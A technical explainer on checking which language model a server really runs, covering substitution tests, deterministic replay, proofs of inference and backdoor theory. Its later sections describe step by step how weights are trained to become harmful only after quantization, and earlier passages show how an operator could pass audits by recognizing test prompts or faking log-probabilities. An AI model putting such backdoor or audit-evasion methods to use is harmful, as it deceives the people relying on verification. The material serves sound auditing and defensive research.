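Gao and colleagues had more success detecting 8-bit copies, perhaps because they used 250 answers, which were longer, and a higher temperature, which makes answers more varied. But Cai and colleagues used similar settings and found that the MMD test's power stayed below 20% for the smaller models they tried. Success seems to depend heavily on the model and how it was quantized.

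Failing to detect an 8-bit copy may do little harm if its answers are almost the same as the original's. But a copy altered to misbehave only after a rare phrase could be harmful, and testing with ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal it either.

### What dilution costs

An operator can also use the substitute for only some requests. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the two models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers. If the substitute answers a randomly chosen share *p* of requests, each probability shifts by *p* times the difference between the models, so the distance to detect is *pd*. Random error in a sample of *n* answers shrinks as 1/√*n*, so the number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/(*pd*)².

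Suppose the right model begins 30% of its answers with "Sure", the substitute begins 70% that way, and this is the largest difference between them, so *d* = 0.4. If the client wants the expected difference to be three times the standard error, it needs

*n* = 9 × 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.4*p*)².

| Share from the substitute | Answers beginning with "Sure" | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 12 |
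| 50% | 50% | 47 |
| 10% | 34% | 1,180 |
| 1% | 30.4% | 118,000 |

If a substitute model gives 10% of the answers instead of all of them, the test needs about 100 times as many answers to detect it. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the MMD test could detect an 8-bit copy of a larger model when the copy gave every answer, but its power fell to about 5%, the level expected by chance, when the copy gave 20% of them.

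Detection takes far fewer requests if the substitute often gives answers that the right model almost never would, because a few of those are enough. If the substitute answers a share *p* of requests, and a share *q* of its answers are of this kind, a client that accepts a 5% risk of seeing none needs about 3/(*pq*) requests, which is 60 for *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.1. The number of requests needed then grows as 1/*p* rather than 1/*p*².

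In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) try to detect substituted models by asking for random digits. Models are poor at producing these, and each is biased in its own way. Among commercial and open models that differed clearly enough, their test, IRIS, typically needed 64 requests to detect a substitute that gave 5% of the answers, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%.

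These figures are for favorable conditions. A stricter version with a fixed false alarm limit needed 80 requests to detect a 30% share with 85% power, and the number of requests it needed followed the 1/*p*² rule. The researchers also excluded 54 of the 272 pairs of models because they were too hard to tell apart, in many cases because the two models were closely related.

### Honest servers that fail the test

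These tests are sensitive to everything that affects the text, not just the weights. A template with a default system message, a different temperature or a penalty on repeated words can each change the distribution of answers. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the test flagged it in only 21% of trials.

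A different server program or processor can also change the text. Cai and colleagues set several services to always pick the most likely token, which should remove chance from the answers. Across 100 prompts, no service's answer exactly matched the one from the researchers' own copy of the model. Rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

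One remedy is to compare the endpoint with several honest versions. Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, take this further. They reason that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a part-time substitute adds individual answers that the right model would be unlikely to write. Their test works as follows:

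1. The reference copy calculates how surprising each answer is, compared with what it would expect from its own answers. If an answer's total surprise is 52 where the copy would expect 40 with a standard deviation of 4, the score is (52 − 40)/4 = 3.
2. The test finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shared shift.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest settings produced in local trials.

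On 26 endpoints that the researchers treated as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and a substitute model answering 10% of them, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The MMD and rank tests had no power to detect substitution in the main comparisons after the researchers adjusted them to allow for the same honest endpoints. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took up to eight minutes on a graphics card.

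The local trials have to cover the settings that real servers use. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developers' own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

An audit that allows for honest variation also misses some swaps. The hardest swap to detect was Qwen3.6-27B substituted for the newer Qwen3.8-27B, and for one deployment the test's power on long answers never exceeded 7%. Endpoints with 4-bit weights almost always passed when answers were short. A service that openly adds its own system message failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although nobody had accused it of changing the model.

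### Detecting change without a reference copy

Some servers can return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These contain far more information than the single token the server picked. The test by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sends the letter "x" and asks for one token. It averages each candidate token's log-probability over the repeats, then measures the average absolute change since an earlier date. If one token went from −1.20 to −1.25 and another from −2.40 to −2.31, the statistic would be (0.05 + 0.09)/2 = 0.07. As with the MMD, shuffling the samples shows whether the change is larger than expected by chance.

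This test could detect a model after a single step of further training. Running it every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed what had changed, and the test can't distinguish new weights from a new graphics card or server version. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the model marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

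In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes from the returned tokens alone. They look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. To find them, they send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that don't always give the same token. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, which sharply changes the mix of tokens returned. For most services, finding enough such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests.

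### What changes on a local server

Nearly all of this evidence comes from commercial services or simulations of them. The main exception is Zhang, Zhang and Qin's test of IRIS on an Ollama server with six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. IRIS identified the right size 92.7% of the time from one answer and 99.8% of the time from eight answers. The test shows that a client can recognize a smaller model from the same family, but the models ran at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, repeating a prompt adds almost no evidence.

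A client with free access to a local server can test it without paying fees, but testing takes time. At 50 tokens per second and 30 tokens per answer, the 1,180 answers in the dilution example would take about 12 minutes, and the 118,000 answers would take about 20 hours. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so a client that tests every day needs a stricter threshold.

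Many local models are small enough for the client to run a reference copy and compare its answers with the server's. The reference should be the approved file, for example the same 4-bit GGUF of Qwen3.5-4B, run with the same template, settings and server version. Comparing against the publisher's full-precision weights instead could flag a server that is correctly running the approved quantized file.

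Matching the hardware as well should remove much of the noise. Answers from commercial services vary partly because the server processes many users' requests together, and the mix affects rounding. On an otherwise idle machine, the same prompt at temperature zero should normally give the same answer each time. The company with the forgotten test model could save 20 such answers when it approves a file and compare them every morning. A difference would show only that something had changed, and the cause might be a software update. The almost-tied prompts may be harder to find on such a machine, because finding them relies on seeing the answer vary.

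A determined operator could still keep the approved model loaded and use it whenever a request looks like a test. The letter "x" and requests for random digits are easy to recognize, and the operator's software also supplies the log-probabilities, so it could falsify them. Ordinary prompts are harder to recognize as tests. Better still, the client could save answers that its staff received in normal work and have the reference copy score them later, as in the test by Mei and colleagues, which needs only one answer per prompt. The operator would then not know, when answering a request, whether the client would check it.

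From the answers alone, the client learns only whether a batch of them fits the expected distribution. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this test with checks that use a random seed shared by the server and the verifier, which require the operator's cooperation.

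## Can a server prove that an answer came from the stated weights?

A cooperative operator can give the client more evidence than the text of an answer. The server can use random numbers that the client chose, send a summary of its intermediate calculations, or attach a mathematical proof. Most of these methods require a verifier to rerun the request on a reference copy of the model and compare the results. This comparison is difficult because two runs of the same model can produce different text even when the operator is honest.

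### Why two honest runs differ

One cause is the deliberate randomness at temperatures above zero. The server generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so fixing the seed removes this difference.

The other cause is rounding, which also made honestly quantized files differ between machines. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. If a machine kept three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 would give 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) would give 1.01.

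A graphics card splits each long sum into parts and adds the parts together. The program that does this, called a kernel, often splits the sum differently when the server is processing more requests at once (*LLM-42*, 2026). A colleague's request arriving at the same time as yours can therefore change your answer. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that only the number of other requests mattered, not their contents.

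*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often these small differences change the chosen token. In five models at temperature zero, batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of mathematics problems was 0.48%. If each token independently had that chance of changing, about three quarters of 300-token answers would contain at least one changed token. In an experiment cited in *DiFR*, 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

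Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. An early version by Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, according to Cankaya, though DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. Chu and colleagues limit the slowdown by rechecking only the steps where the two highest-scoring tokens have close scores. For two models, rechecking 15% to 19% of steps was enough to make every answer repeatable.

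vLLM and SGLang have both offered an optional batch-invariant mode since late 2025. llama.cpp accepts a seed, but its documentation warns that results can vary with batch size. An operator can avoid most of this variation by having llama.cpp handle one request at a time.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of graphics card. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports kernels that give identical results on three generations of NVIDIA cards, but only for a model's linear layers.

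### Checking tokens against a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, tolerates small rounding differences. It relies on how vLLM and many other servers sample. The model scores every possible next token, then the server adds random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can calculate which token the server should have picked.

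Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are two candidates for the next word. All the numbers here are invented:

| | "red" | "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the reference copy | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Noise from the shared seed | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The expected token is "green". An honest server whose scores differ by 0.01 because of rounding still returns "green", and the verifier records a shortfall of zero. A quantized copy might score the words 4.2 and 2.9, which gives totals of 4.5 and 4.4, so it returns "red". The verifier then records the gap between the two totals on the reference copy:

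4.7 − 4.3 = 0.4.

The verifier averages the shortfalls over many tokens, capping extreme values, and compares the result with averages from servers known to be honest. The reference copy can process the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass, without generating the answer again. This typically handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

Token-DiFR was tested on three models with eight to 30 billion weights. Success was measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of honest and dishonest servers, counting only thresholds with a false alarm rate of up to 1%. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. 8-bit copies often pass the statistical tests that need no help from the server, but Token-DiFR detected them within a few thousand tokens.

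The method is this sensitive because the seed leaves the operator almost no choice of tokens. More than 98% of an honest server's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. An operator who uses a cheaper model can adjust its temperature so that its answers look about as probable as an honest server's. In the experiments, this defeated a simpler test but not Token-DiFR.

The smallest errors were harder to detect when the honest servers used different graphics cards. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard test could reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the verifier's hardware and software matched the server's, but not when the honest group included two types of card.

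The client should choose the seed, because an operator who chose it could try several and keep the answer they preferred. The verifier also needs to know exactly how the server turns a seed into noise. At temperature zero, the check needs no seed because there is no noise. But if clients normally use a higher temperature, a dishonest operator could run the stated model only for requests at temperature zero.

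### Fingerprints of the calculation

A single token is weak evidence of which model produced it, because different models often pick the same token. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, instead compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output, usually thousands per token. The server and the verifier use a shared random matrix to compress their activations to a short list, perhaps eight or 32 numbers, then measure the distance between the lists. This detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

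TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer, encoded as a polynomial to save space. *DiFR* describes TOPLOC's single fixed threshold as unable to detect quantization. But with a threshold fitted to each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints also detected 4-bit copies within a few tokens, so the fixed threshold seems to be the weakness. Activation-DiFR needed about half as much data as TOPLOC to detect a subtler change on matching hardware.

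Neither fingerprint shows how the server chose the tokens. An operator could write the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the approved model, and send correct activations. The researchers argue that this saves nothing, because the operator still has to run the approved model. But the approved model can process a finished text several times faster than it can generate one, so the operator could still save time.

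In both methods, the verifier needs the weights and a machine that can run them. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full rerun. The server commits to its activations by sending a short value that fixes them, much as the root of a hash tree fixes a set of files. The verifier then asks about selected layers, and the server proves which activations it committed to there. For a Llama 2 model, the paper reports that this adds 0.97% to the server's time to run the model, and that checking takes 0.12% of that running time.

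The commitment prevents the server from changing its record after it learns which layers the verifier will check, but it doesn't prove that the approved model produced the record. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the protection against wrong answers is statistical and depends on how the verifier selects its questions. Their method also needs a trusted party to generate the public parameters and discard the secret used to create them.

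### Reproducing every bit

Unlike Token-DiFR, which allows some tolerance, Cankaya looks for an exact match. If the verifier knows enough about the original run, rounding errors become predictable and the results should match to the last bit. Unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers gave identical results when the card type, software versions, quantization, batch size and division of work between cards stayed the same, even on separate cards of the same type.

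The exceptions came from kernels in which many parts of the card add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Qwen3 8B in the GPTQ format gave varying results with such a kernel and repeatable results with a different kernel.

Most of the information the verifier needs is fixed when the server starts. Only the batch size changes during use, and the server can record it as one whole number per step. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA card on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need the same card. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model, and one covered a complete pass through it.

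Other evidence suggests that exact replay is harder in everyday use. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds driver versions, request order and the state of the server's prompt cache to the list, and warns that replay can fail even with a full record. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input gave different tokens. A mismatch may therefore only mean that the record is incomplete, though an exact match is still very strong evidence.

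| Method | What the server supplies | What the verifier runs | What the check can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | an answer made with the agreed seed | the full model, once over the answer | wrong weights, settings or seed |
| Activation-DiFR | a few compressed activations | the full model, once over the answer | wrong weights, within a few tokens |
| TOPLOC | the largest final-layer activations | the full model, once over the answer | a wrong model or prompt, and some changes of precision |
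| TensorCommitments | a commitment, then proofs about selected layers | short checks without the full model | tampering that affects the selected layers |
| Bit-exact replay | the results and a record of hardware, software and batch sizes | an exact rerun or emulation | any change that alters a bit, including unreported requests in the batch |

### Proofs without a reference copy

A cryptographic proof of inference lets the client check an answer without having the weights. This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and a claimed product is simple to test. If the server reports that *AB* = *C*, the client picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*.

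Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and *C* with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). For *r* = (1, 10), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* both equal (239, 543). If the server had reported 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would be (239, 553), and the test would reject the result. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications by the usual method, and the test takes about 50 million.

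The client still needs the matrices for this test. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses a more powerful technique called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about the committed numbers at one random point. The server can prove that last claim without sending all the numbers. The whole process looks like this:

1. A fixed program converts the published weights to integers and hashes them into a tree. Anyone with the weights can repeat this and get the same root.
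2. The client sends its prompt and a random number, which determines the sampling seed.
3. The server computes the answer and commits to the intermediate values.
4. The server hashes these commitments to get the random choices that the client would otherwise have to make, then builds the proof.
5. The client checks the proof against the root, the prompt and the answer.

A valid proof shows that the committed model gives this answer to this prompt. The client has to supply the prompt in its final form, with the chat template already applied. Otherwise, the server could add hidden instructions to the prompt and still produce a valid proof.

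The proof also applies only to exact integer arithmetic, so the server has to run an integer version of the model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on the knowledge benchmark MMLU. A client who wants proofs must in effect accept another quantized copy, though anyone can rebuild this one exactly.

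Only systems that also hide the weights are properly called zero-knowledge proofs, though people often use the name for all such systems. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal them. This doesn't matter for a model that anyone can download.

### How large a model can a server prove?

The largest model whose output has been proved so far appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the system used, which also hides the weights. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics card. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

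| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Seal, Then Sample (2026) | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 13.9 hours, including running the model | 4.3 MiB | 46 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | about 9 s per request on average | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

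The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve's average comes from batches of 24 requests, and a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times normal GPU use. For Sable, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

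FlashProve's proofs also leave parts of an answer unchecked. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, each proof by default checks a single token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the server has cut a reply short. Sable covers every generated token, the sampling and where the answer ends.

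An error in the verifier could cause it to accept a false proof. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean alongside the fast one in C++. Both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match.

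Checking only part of the computation takes less work. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the server committed to 163 chunks of the computation and proved five. The whole process took 13.9 hours. Sealing the chunks and proving the sample took 21 minutes of that, and running the integer model took nearly all the rest. If only one chunk were false, a random sample of five would include it about 3% of the time.

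*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses sampling, but lets the server run its usual floating-point model and accepts results within a rounding tolerance. At the default settings, an operator could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the usual ways to save money, such as using a smaller model, affect far more than half of the computation. This argument is reasonable for a seller cutting costs, but an attacker who wants to change one sentence could stay well below the limit.

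### Auditing an office server

These proofs are poorly suited to the company running Qwen3.5-4B on an office server. FlashProve needs an 80-gigabyte graphics card and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and Solberg ran Sable on a card with 96 gigabytes. Both systems also use their own integer versions of a model, so neither can prove an answer that Ollama computed from a GGUF file.

Rerunning every answer makes little sense either, because a client with a machine fast enough to do that could run the model itself and ignore the server. Random audits are more practical. One slower computer can check a few answers overnight for the whole office, as long as it can hold and run the approved file.

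Suppose the server gives 500 answers a day and an auditor checks 2% of them, or about ten. If the operator replaces 150 answers over some period, and an audit always recognizes a replaced answer, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the operator swapped the model for every request, the auditor would almost certainly notice on the first day. Detecting smaller changes requires more text than one answer provides. Auditing 50 answers of 300 tokens each in a working week gives 15,000 tokens, which should be enough for Token-DiFR to detect an 8-bit copy served in place of a 16-bit model.

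As with the statistical tests, the auditor should choose from saved answers to ordinary requests. Token-DiFR also requires the client to save the prompts, settings and seeds. Its ready-made software works with vLLM. With Ollama or llama.cpp, it is simpler for the office to use temperature zero for all its work, so that a request at zero doesn't stand out as a possible test. Staff would get less varied answers, and an audit could still expose a bad answer only after somebody had used it.

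## Does a verified model work, and is it safe?

Suppose the company has Qwen's signed weights, a 4-bit copy that several people rebuilt exactly, and an attested server that loads this copy. It knows which model answers its staff and where that model came from, but not whether the model works or is safe. For most purposes, a short test can settle whether the model can do the work. No test can yet settle whether whoever trained it also taught it to misbehave.

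### Honest files that don't work

Patodiya's *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports how often files in Ollama's official library fail completely. In August 2026 Patodiya ran 305 of them, covering every eligible version from 15 model lines that could write code and took up at most 8 gigabytes. Patodiya also ran 22 popular files from quantizers on Hugging Face. Each model wrote short Python functions, and a program checked whether they worked.

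Seven of the 305 official files were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 tasks in HumanEval+, a standard programming benchmark, and the seventh solved six. Four were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. All seven stored models of at most four billion weights at 2 or 3 bits per weight. The library sample had 48 such files, so about one in seven of them failed.

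The broken models still produced text at normal speed. When Patodiya asked for a function that returns the length of a string, the 2-bit Qwen model wrote a few random words and then repeated "program" until it reached the length limit. A 3-bit version wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what the function should do, but not the code to do it.

Patodiya first thought five of these files were faulty conversions, after comparing them with another quantizer's calibrated copies. Patodiya revised that diagnosis after quantizing the original weights without an importance matrix, as the files' metadata suggested Ollama's library had done. All 434 tensors matched in each of the four Qwen files. The Phi file also matched once Patodiya gave 32 tensors the format used in the library's copy. Patodiya didn't rebuild the two Llama files, so they remain unexplained.

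All five rebuilt files were therefore honest quantizations of the right weights. Adding an importance matrix, with everything else unchanged, repaired most of the Qwen files at least partly:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Tasks solved without calibration | Tasks solved with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 of 164 | 106–113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 of 164 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 of 164 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 of 164 | 80–86 |

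The library's 4-bit copy of the same model solves 132. Patodiya doesn't know why the calibrated 3-bit files do worse than the 2-bit one. Uncalibrated copies of the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked at all four levels, so the recipe alone doesn't predict a failure, and someone has to run each file to find out whether it works.

### A 15-task acceptance test

Running all 164 tasks on every file would take a long time, so Patodiya used a shorter test to find files that might not work. Patodiya based the test on results from 24 versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, 23 of which worked. All 23 solved the same 39 tasks. The test uses the first 15 of these, which a working model should solve easily.

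A file that solves fewer than nine of the 15 tasks needs further checking. It is considered suspect if it solves at most two while higher-precision copies of the same model typically solve at least eight. Patodiya ran the suspect files on the full benchmark and counted a file as non-functional if it solved less than 10% of the tasks. Generating the 15 answers took a median of 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

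To find out what the short test missed, Patodiya ran other tasks on 66 files that had not been flagged as suspect and found none that were non-functional. The random part of that sample represents 223 files, of which up to 22 could still be non-functional, at 95% confidence.

Partial damage is much easier to miss. The 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed 13 of the 15 tasks but solved only 10 of 49 others, while a 4-bit copy solved 28. Comparing a copy with higher-precision ones also fails when those score poorly. All 12 versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, including the 16-bit one, solved between one and six of the 15 tasks, so none counted as suspect. Every task is in Python, so a model could pass and still be useless for other work, such as answering customers' letters in French.

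Measuring perplexity can help check an untested model without running code it has written. The five broken files Patodiya measured had perplexities between 27 and about 5,700 times that of the full-precision model, while the 4-bit copies stayed within about 5% of it. Patodiya suggests that libraries measure perplexity before publication, run the 15 tasks, and give any doubtful file the full benchmark. In October, the library was still distributing the five broken files unchanged.

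The test has to use the same chat template and server as the real deployment. Two community copies of deepseek-coder-6.7B came without a template, so Ollama used a generic one. The copies solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks with the generic template, and 98 and 101 with the model's own format.

### Weights that become harmful when someone quantizes them

The files in Patodiya's study were broken unintentionally, but the attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which weights become harmful only after an honest quantization, is deliberate. It works because many different weights round to the same code. With a scale of 0.05, for example, every weight between 0.175 and 0.225 gets code 4, which the server restores as 0.20. An attacker can therefore move a weight from 0.18 to 0.22 without changing the quantized file.

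The attack works in this order:

1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave.
2. The attacker estimates how far each weight can move without changing its code.
3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but keeps every weight within its range. The full-precision model loses the bad behavior, while its quantized version keeps it.
4. The attacker publishes the full-precision weights. Somebody else quantizes them and uploads the result.

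The second step is harder for GGUF than in the example, because the program chooses each scale based on the whole block. The researchers fixed the weights that matter most for the scale and let each of the others move only toward its restored value, such as from 0.18 toward 0.20. Some codes can still change, but enough stay the same.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate altered model for each behavior:

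| Measurement | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the altered coding model looked safer than the original, which would make it attractive to download. Its MMLU score fell only from 65.7% to 64.6% after quantization, so a general benchmark would not reveal the attack. A single set of weights could carry the attack in nine GGUF formats, though the attack was weaker in some. In another experiment, attempts to make a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights answer harmful requests succeeded 8% of the time at full precision and 93.7% of the time after 4-bit quantization.

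A valid signature and a matching rebuild don't rule out this attack. But the attacker must control the source weights, so an outsider can't use it on weights that really come from Qwen. The risk is greater with modified models from unknown accounts.

The attack doesn't need a second file if the server quantizes the weights when it loads them. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a model with nine billion weights behind two endpoints that used identical weights on disk and differed only in quantization. The model behaved normally at 16 bits and carried out the attack at 4 bits.

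*AGENTQ* recommends comparing a model's answers at full precision and after quantization. This works well if the bad behavior is common. If a model refuses 24% of ordinary requests, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in 20 requests is 1 − 0.76²⁰, or about 99.6%. But the attack in *AGENTQ* also requires a trigger, so the tester would have to search for that too. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes attackers who make the harm look like a natural limitation of the model. A tester who knows that untampered 2-bit files sometimes fail could easily attribute the harm to rounding.

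### Defenses against quantization attacks

The simplest defense adds a little random noise to the weights before quantization, which moves many of them out of the ranges the attacker chose. Egashira and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored code security in a Qwen2.5 model without much loss of quality. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough and 0.001 made the model noticeably worse, so the right amount has to be found by experiment for each model.

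In *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose QuantGuard, which changes selected rounding decisions instead. It uses a small set of harmless sample texts to keep the model's answers close to those at full precision. In tests on six models, QuantGuard reduced attacks to about the level of a clean model. The tests covered three 4-bit and 8-bit formats, none of them GGUF.

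Another method, QVec, subtracts the change that quantization makes to the weights. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that QVec cut the success rate of attacks on a small image classifier from over 97% to under 2%. The method seems to reduce quality more in language models.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared these defenses with their own. ReQOR gives the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer the same harmless inputs and finds the main ways in which their outputs differ. It then adds a correction that restores the full-precision result in those respects. In the hardest case for QuantGuard, a Gemma 2 model with two billion weights learned to fulfill harmful requests after quantization:

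| Defense | Harmful requests fulfilled | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 0 |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 43.3% | +1.7 points |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0% | −2.7 points |
| QVec | 0% | −11.4 points |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | −0.3 points |
| ReQOR, full version | 0% | +0.9 points |

QuantGuard reduced the same attack to less than 1% on the three other models, so the Gemma result may be an exception. Seo and colleagues also tried a different attack, which inserts a few very large weights so that their neighbors round to zero. The earlier defenses largely failed against it, but ReQOR still worked. A smaller version of the correction adds about 3.2% to the model's memory use, and the server has to run it alongside the quantized weights.

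All of these defenses assume that the full-precision model is harmless, and they don't remove a backdoor that is already active in it. They also change what the server runs, so anyone who wants to rebuild a protected file has to repeat the defense. For the noise method, the quantizer would need to record the random seed.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains something the attacker chose. Editing a chat template can create one, but the backdoors discussed here are in the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some of these are undetectable under a formal definition.

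Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as a few cents in the amount requested, and reverse the decision. Write *h* for an honestly trained model and *h*′ for one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D* that answers 1 when it suspects something, the difference

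|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the security setting *n* grows. In other words, the test flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones.

There are two main constructions, with different assumptions. In the first, *D* can only send inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a part to the model that changes the output if the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. This works for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist.

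In the second, *D* receives all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method exactly but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers in a special way. To tell the two models apart, *D* would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers two kinds of simple network, each with one hidden layer.

For language models, the first result is a strong reason not to rely on testing answers alone. It doesn't guarantee that the extra signature check stays hidden from somebody who can read the weights, as users of open models can. The second result doesn't apply to Qwen or Llama, which have many layers and a different design.

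Later work has extended the theory without closing that gap. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version for deep networks in which even a detector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. The result applies to networks that begin with a fixed layer of random numbers and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs with almost the same output, but it doesn't make a model obey a secret phrase.

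Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a method by other researchers that does cover some language models. It depends on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow for practical use, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs. The 2022 proofs don't carry over to modern networks, so *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) offers a conjecture instead.

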